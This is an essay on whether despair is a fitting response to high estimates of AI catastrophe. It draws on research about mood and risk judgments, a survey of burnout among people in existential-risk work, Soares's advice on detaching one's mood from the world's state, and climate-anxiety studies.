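In 1983 Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky had people read a short account of a tragic event and then estimate how common various risks were. The account raised their estimates for many risks, regardless of how closely each risk resembled the story. A happy story lowered the estimates by a comparable amount. So reading about a death from cancer could raise people's estimates of how many die in floods, even though the story gave them no evidence about floods.

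Unpleasant feelings don't all affect estimates of risk in the same way. In an experiment with a nationally representative sample of 973 Americans after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Jennifer Lerner and her colleagues found that fear raised people's estimates of risk, while anger lowered them. The result for anger is hard to reconcile with Sandman's finding that outrage makes a danger seem larger. Despair is a different emotion from both fear and anger, and may have its own effect.

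Research on depression gives a reason not to treat cheerful people as neutral judges. In 2012 Michael Moore and David Fresco combined 75 studies, with more than 7,000 participants, that compared people's judgments with an objective standard. On average, people with symptoms of depression were too positive by 0.14 standard deviations, and people without them by 0.29. The effects are small, and many of the tasks were about a person's own control or performance rather than the future of the world, but the results suggest that a low mood can sometimes make a person's judgments more accurate.

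Even a sizeable effect of mood couldn't by itself account for the gap between Omar's estimate and Ruth's. Suppose a bad winter doubles a person's odds of catastrophe. Omar would go from 15 to 26 percent. If Ruth's estimate were 98 percent when she was cheerful, it would rise to 99. To get from 15 to 99 percent, mood would have to multiply the odds by about 560, and nothing in these experiments suggests an effect of that size. Mood could shift her estimate more if it affected every step of her reasoning. If someone thinks each of four survival routes has a 90 percent chance of failing, and a low mood raises each figure to 95, their estimate of catastrophe goes from 66 to 81 percent without any noticeable mistake.

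A high estimate probably also contributes to despair. Garfinkel thinks that believing you will probably die soon is bad for a large proportion of people, and it would be strange if it weren't. Ruth's high estimate could therefore be making her despair, while her despair keeps the estimate high. Her despair could still fit, because 99 percent could be correct whatever caused her to believe it. But if her despair had helped to produce the estimate, she couldn't offer the estimate as an independent justification for her despair.

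She could partly check whether her mood affects her estimate by writing down a figure for each of the four routes once a month, without looking at the earlier ones, and noting how she has been sleeping. If her total is 99 percent in February and 93 in June, and nothing has happened in AI in between, some of the difference probably comes from the effect of the weather on her mood. Omar should keep the same diary, since his estimate of 15 percent may be low partly because he is happily married.

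## What people who expect catastrophe feel, and whether the estimate should govern the feeling

Ruth and Omar may learn from their diaries how much their moods affect their estimates, but not whether other people with similar estimates feel the same way. In 2026 Spencer Greenberg, who runs the self-improvement website ClearerThinking.org, surveyed people in roughly their line of work. He described the results on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, which advises people on how to do good with their careers. Of the respondents, 59 percent said they had experienced burnout, 54 percent anxiety or worry, and 29 percent hopelessness or depression.

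### Who answered, and what they ticked

Clearer Thinking openly invited anyone who worked, or had once worked, on existential risk, AI safety, climate change, animal welfare, global health or similar problems, so the respondents were not all AI researchers. They answered anonymously in about five minutes, or up to fifteen with the optional parts. Between 60 and 110 people answered each question. *Spencer Greenberg on staying sane while trying to save the world* (Rodriguez, 2026) gives the total as about 80. Most respondents were between 25 and 45 and had spent less than ten years in their field.

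Twenty-nine percent of 80 people is 23 people. Even if Greenberg's sample had been random, which it wasn't, the true figure could easily be anything from 19 to 39 percent. An invitation to discuss psychological challenges will attract people who have them, but it will also miss anyone too worn out to respond.

Respondents chose their difficulties from a list, and the median person chose six. Trouble switching off after work was the most common, chosen by 68 percent, while 22 percent chose fear of death, their own or other people's. Just over half said their difficulties harmed their effectiveness at least moderately, and 45 percent had considered cutting back or leaving. Very few seemed to have a clinical anxiety or depressive disorder, so the usual complaint was long-term strain in people who were still managing to work.

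Greenberg made "hopelessness or depression" a single item on the list because the two so often go together, which is reasonable for a short questionnaire but unhelpful here. A man can be depressed about his divorce and have no view about the next century, and Ruth could despair of the next century without being depressed. Research on "deaths of despair" (suicides and deaths from drugs and alcohol) has a similar problem. Milona and Stockdale (2025), in *Despair*, quote social scientists who complain that this research has neither defined despair nor measured it.

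Rodriguez's summary also gives no breakdown by p(doom). The 23 people could be nearly all like Ruth, nearly all like Omar, or people who work on chicken welfare and rarely think about AI. We therefore can't tell from the survey whether despair depends on the estimate.

### Catastrophe or an ordinary hard job

In an online discussion of the results, one commenter doubted that expecting catastrophe explained much of them, since young academics also work long hours, compete for status and worry about their next contract. With a language model's help, the commenter compared figures for early-career academics with Greenberg's.

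| Difficulty | Greenberg's respondents | Early-career academics |
|---|---|---|
| Switching off from work | 68% | 78% of PhD students put work–life balance among their top five concerns |
| Impostor syndrome | 60% | 42% had frequent impostor thoughts |
| Anxiety | 54% | 17% or 39% had symptoms of a disorder, depending on the study |
| Hopelessness or depression | 29% | 24% or 27% had symptoms of depression, depending on the study |
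| Loneliness | 32% | 24% were severely or very severely lonely, during the pandemic |
| Thoughts of leaving | 45% considered cutting back or leaving | 51% considered leaving over work-related mental health |

The figures in the two columns come from different questions. Ticking "anxiety or worry" on a list is much easier than scoring high on a scale of anxiety symptoms, so the gap between 54 and 17 percent doesn't mean that people who work on catastrophes are three times as anxious. Similarly, many people feel lonely without being severely lonely. The comparison shows that figures like Greenberg's wouldn't be astonishing in a university department, but it doesn't show which group is worse off.

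The sceptic also had a point that vanity makes people prefer to blame their suffering on carrying the fate of humanity rather than on ordinary work problems, such as a manager who emails them on Sundays. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Positive effects of EA on mental health* also draws a comparison with ordinary jobs, but without accusing anyone of vanity. It notes that dentists, librarians and restaurant workers face risks to their wellbeing too.

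Another participant argued the reverse. Academia is miserable because it pays badly, trains too many people and offers them little security, whereas AI safety has plenty of money. If people in AI safety are just as unhappy, something else must be the cause, and the subject is the obvious candidate. In *6 non obvious mental health issues specific to ai safety*, a psychotherapist who treats people in the field also attributes many of their problems to the nature of the work, though by no means all of them are about doom.

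The sceptic replied that the money doesn't make the jobs secure. One 2025 estimate, which is probably too low, counted about 1,100 full-time posts at organisations that describe themselves as working on AI safety. People who run training programmes expected to offer 2,000 to 2,500 research fellowship places in 2026, many lasting only a few months. When one programme followed up 18 of its fellows five months after their funding ended, three had no work.

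The reply weakens the case that their misery has a special cause, but it doesn't show that expecting catastrophe plays no part. A night nurse and a new father may be equally tired for different reasons. Separating the two explanations would require comparing people with the same kind of contract but very different estimates. If Ruth's half of the office were much more hopeless than Omar's, job insecurity couldn't explain the difference. Even then, hopelessness might have raised the estimates, rather than the other way round.

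### Feelings that change while the estimate stays put

The case of a student called Nathan comes closer to a test, because his feelings changed and his beliefs mostly didn't. He wrote *A note of caution on believing things on a gut level* in response to Carlsmith's essay on bringing gut feelings into line with beliefs. He had already believed that AI might cause a catastrophe, but about six months before he wrote, he began to feel it on a gut level. His own eventual death also began to feel real to him.

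He became depressed and lost much of his motivation to work. He thought less clearly, put off exams, and ran his university's effective altruism group badly. He also came to care more about his own survival and less about helping others. But he examined his beliefs about AI much more closely, and he thinks his opinions on AI safety are now somewhat better. He judged that this benefit did not outweigh the harm.

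Nathan warns against generalising from his case. He has a form of obsessive-compulsive disorder that involves rumination, he had other troubles at the time, and he had always been good at acting on beliefs he didn't feel, so he had little to gain from feeling this one. He also began thinking about his own death at the same time as everyone's, and it is hard to say how much of the damage each thought did. Carlsmith answered that how to handle such feelings is a practical question, separate from whether they track the truth, and that both questions matter.

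*Burnout, depression, and AI safety* suggests that people check whether AI is behind their hopelessness by comparing the history of their mood with the history of their estimate. If someone gave AI safety poor odds for years and felt fine, the odds probably aren't making them miserable now. This is useful advice, especially for a person who has stopped sleeping or lost a relationship and blames superintelligence. But it would have misled someone like Nathan, whose feelings came well after his belief. A long period of calm shows that the belief alone wasn't enough to cause distress then, but it could still be contributing now.

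Other people describe very different reactions to what seem to be similar odds. One parent with a young son was far from confident that humanity had even a 99 percent chance of surviving advanced AI, and cried after reading a detailed scenario of how it might go. This parent had already taken it hard when a friend's spouse was diagnosed with an illness that kills one patient in a hundred. A father of a two-year-old, who lectures on global catastrophes and thinks about the danger every day, says it doesn't bother him very much. He reasons that his son is more likely than not to grow old, and that the boy had worse odds as a newborn in intensive care. Neither parent gives an exact figure, so their estimates may differ more than they seem to.

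One woman who strongly expects doom keeps herself calm and working by staying in the frame of mind that "we will win". This seems to help her, but it is uncomfortably close to the habit Yudkowsky warned against in "Death With Dignity", since she can't expect both doom and victory. Whether she is deceiving herself depends on whether she means "we will win" as a forecast or as encouragement.

These accounts cover only a handful of people, who chose to write about their feelings or had friends who did, so we can't infer from them how common each reaction is. They do show that someone can have a high estimate without despairing, and that someone with a much lower one can cry over it. They don't show which of these people are responding correctly.

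### A gauge with twelve settings

Nate Soares puts the chance of extinction within ten years above 50 percent, but he thinks people shouldn't try to make their mood match the state of the world. Writing as So8res (2015), he observed in *Replacing guilt* that many people drive themselves mostly by guilt and shame. The series that followed includes the essays "Being unable to despair" and "Detach the grim-o-meter".

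Soares uses "grim-o-meter" to mean a person's internal gauge of how bad things are. He has met many people who believe they must become grimmer with each new danger they learn about. When they hear of an earthquake, they feel guilty if they can't stay solemn for long enough. Soares doesn't object to the gauge, but he thinks these people have connected it to the wrong thing.

One of his reasons is that the gauge is too crude. He says it has seven settings, or twelve at best, which is too few to register the condition of billions of people and everything that might happen to their descendants. If someone connected it to the state of the world anyway, it would either stick at maximum or swing in response to events that have little to do with that person's own life. His other reason is that grimness is meant to help a person buckle down when a task gets hard. They should be able to relax once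 the task is over, and he sees nothing wrong with facing the world's troubles in the morning and enjoying a picnic in the afternoon.

In the same group of essays, Soares also urges readers to see how dark the world is, accept that they may lose, and draw resolve rather than guilt from this. *A Way To Be Okay*, an essay on existential dread, describes an approach that its author believes resembles Soares's. He says it involves no self-deception and no "cauterizing" of parts of oneself.

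Greenberg reaches a similar conclusion with a thought experiment he credits to the psychiatrist David Burns. People imagine a dial that sets how much fear they feel, then choose whether to leave it where it is, turn it to zero, or set it somewhere in between. Rodriguez, who was interviewing him, said she would turn hers most of the way down, though a moment earlier she had said she was still drawn to the idea that a great deal of fear was simply the correct response.

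She may not have been contradicting herself. The dial shows how much fear she would find useful, not how much is correct, and much of Soares's case likewise shows only which feelings are useful. Constant grimness may exhaust Ruth and do her no good even if there is just as much to be grim about.

His picnic example is a better argument than it looks. Ruth despairs about whether humanity will survive, but at the picnic she is enjoying the sandwiches, the weather and her friends, and if those are good, her enjoyment is accurate. Her cheerful mood would misrepresent the odds of catastrophe only if it included optimism about them. So she can accept that feelings ought to be accurate and still have a pleasant afternoon, without having to adjust her feelings.

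The usual worry about this advice is that people who separate their mood from their beliefs may lose track of what they care about. The parent who wept over the scenario would say that extinction is bad chiefly because of the enormous value it would destroy over trillions of years, but the tears were about one small boy. A parent who had learned never to feel anything about the subject might have kept believing that they were moved by the trillions of years, and might have spent too much of the boy's childhood at the office.

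A commenter on *A Way To Be Okay* says that if their left arm turned into a rooster, they would look for some way to be contented, but they would defend their right to be angry about the arm and would plan to do something about it. The commenter can be both contented and angry because the two feelings are about different things. Someone who gave up the anger to protect their contentment might eventually drop the plan to do something about the arm.

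Soares can accept most of this. A person who goes on the picnic can still cry on the way home, and Soares wants people to look at what is wrong. The worry does apply to someone who stops feeling anything about the future, which some people may do if they follow his advice too zealously. How much they lose will vary. Nathan's feelings once matched his beliefs, but this improved his opinions only slightly, and he now deliberately keeps his distance from the suffering of animals and the possibility of vast suffering in the future.

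### Whether hopeless people do less

The practical case against despair assumes that it stops people from working. Milona and Stockdale consider some loss of motivation part of despair itself. They define despair as a kind of sadness in which a person experiences the loss of reasons to take seriously what she wants. A novelist who despairs of publishing sees no point in writing for publication. She may still finish the book because she promised a dying relative she would, but she will be working against her despair.

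Only observation can settle how much less people do, and there are no good studies of this among AI researchers. Climate change is the nearest subject with a large literature. Ogunbode and colleagues (2022), in *Climate anxiety, wellbeing and pro-environmental action*, analysed questionnaires from 12,246 people in 32 countries. More anxious people had worse mental wellbeing in 31 of the countries. They also reported more environmentally friendly behaviour in 24, but more activism in only 12. So anxiety tends to go with action, but more reliably with small actions than with activism.

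People can be anxious without being hopeless, however. In *How hope and doubt affect climate change mobilization*, Marlon and colleagues (2019) surveyed Americans about different kinds of doubt and hope. People who doubted that humanity would do enough were, if anything, more supportive of climate policy and more willing to be politically active, while those who thought the outcome was beyond human control were less so. Hope that people would act to solve the problem went with more engagement, and hope that God or nature would solve it went with less.

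This matches the difference between Ruth's 99 percent and the thought that nothing anyone does can matter. Van Valkengoed and Steg (2019) found something compatible in *Meta-analyses of factors motivating climate change adaptation behaviour*, which drew on 106 studies from 23 countries of how people prepare for hazards such as floods and storms. Negative feelings were among the strongest correlates of preparing, as were people's beliefs that they could take the precautions and that the precautions would work.

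These are all correlations, and it isn't obvious which way the causation runs. Greenberg describes a treatment for depression called behavioural activation, in which patients list things they used to enjoy, predict how much they will enjoy them now, do them anyway and then rate how much they did. They usually enjoy them more than they predicted, and their mood tends to improve, even though the question of whether life has a point remains unsettled. Some of his survey's respondents said that their anxiety fell once they began working on the problem, and a couple complained that the form had no option for saying that the work had helped. If doing things makes people less hopeless, then hopeless people will do less on average even if hopelessness doesn't cause inaction.

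An experiment can avoid this problem by changing people's feelings and measuring what they do. Vlasceanu and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, tested eleven short interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One presented climate change in a doom-and-gloom style, and it raised people's willingness to share information about it by 12.1 percent, more than any other intervention. But none of the interventions made participants do more of a tedious on-screen task that got real trees planted, and several made them do less.

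Encouraging people can also backfire. Hornsey and Fielding (2016), in *A cautionary note about messages of hope*, found that good news about progress on carbon emissions weakened people's motivation to reduce them, apparently because it made the danger seem smaller.

Participants in these studies read gloomy material for only a few minutes, which is very different from Ruth's last five years, and most were members of the public deciding about small actions. Climate change can also be more or less severe, so a person who expects it to go badly can still make it go slightly less badly, whereas the catastrophe Ruth expects either happens or doesn't. She could therefore be more tempted to think effort is futile than a climate scientist with an equally gloomy forecast. Specialists also choose their careers partly for reasons that bad news doesn't change, such as liking the mathematics.

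The evidence gives Ruth more reason to watch for fatalism than for gloom. If she still believes her work slightly improves the odds, nothing in these studies suggests that a low estimate of those odds will by itself make her stop working. If she has begun to think the outcome is fixed, the correlations are a warning, though the experiment can't show how strong the effect will be.

### Whether anyone has to feel it

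Suppose that Ruth is right about the odds of catastrophe, that despair fits those odds, and that feeling it wouldn't affect her work. If she feels no despair, is she making a mistake?

The fact that an emotion fits seems to permit it, and perhaps gives some reason to feel it, without making its absence an error. A woman who has heard a very funny joke forty times isn't wrong about the joke if she doesn't laugh. If every fitting emotion were compulsory, we would constantly be failing to admire admirable people we have never heard of. Moellendorf holds that reasons may permit hope but don't usually require it, and the same would then be true of despair.

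But emotions don't seem entirely optional. When something matters to a person and they are thinking about it, having no response at all looks like a failure. Suppose a man learns that the ferry carrying his brother has sunk, says "oh dear", and goes back to his crossword. Either he hasn't taken in the news, or he cares much less about his brother than we supposed.

But his failure is that he doesn't respond at all, and he could respond in several ways. He could be terrified, if the lifeboats are still out, or grief-stricken, or busy phoning the coastguard and feel nothing until days later. Any of these would show that he understood what happened and that it mattered to him. Likewise, if Ruth has never felt anything about the likely death of everyone she loves, she may not have taken in her own estimate, which is roughly what Carlsmith suspected of himself. If she feels dread, sorrow, or a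 steady determination with some sorrow in it, she has taken it in, and it is hard to see what mistake despair would correct.

Someone who thinks despair is required could reply that dread is for uncertain outcomes, and that catastrophe isn't uncertain enough for Ruth. The reply has some force if she gives catastrophe a probability of 99.99 percent. At 99 percent, its force depends on whether she may treat survival as ruled out. If she may not, dread is still available to her, as sorrow is either way.

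An emotion can also fit without being constant. In *Do Reasons Expire?*, Berislav Marušić (2018) describes how soon his grief diminished after his mother's death. She was still dead and still mattered to him, so his reason to grieve seemed as good as before, yet it would be strange to call his recovery a mistake. Greenberg describes the same thing over a single day. Three or four days after a death, a bereaved person will eat breakfast without thinking of it, and the sadness will come back in the afternoon. He thinks this is just as well, because nobody could function if the sadness stayed at full strength.

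An emotion doesn't fit just because it helps someone function. But a bereaved person who eats breakfast without thinking about the death doesn't need that excuse, because she has no inaccurate feeling about it. She would be mistaken if she thought about the death and felt that it hardly mattered. The facts about a loss limit what someone can correctly feel when she thinks about it, but they don't determine how often she must think about it. If they did, a person who knew about every war and illness in the world would never be allowed to stop thinking about them.

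Ruth also has less control over her despair than the word "should" suggests. Milona and Stockdale point out that people can't choose whether to despair simply by an act of will. Their example is a medical student at the top of her class who believes she will get through her training but sinks into despair about it anyway. Ruth can't set her despair to 99 percent of maximum, but she can decide what to read before bed, whether to picture the disaster in detail, whom to talk to and when to stop work. Her estimate should affect some of those decisions, since she may need to picture the disaster to prevent it, but her health and her friends should affect them too.

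A person's estimate of the chance of catastrophe rules out some feelings. If she is right to put it at 99 percent, confidence that humanity will be fine doesn't fit, even if it helps her. If a better argument later lowers her estimate to 40 percent, any despair she still feels about survival no longer fits, even if it takes her months to get over it.
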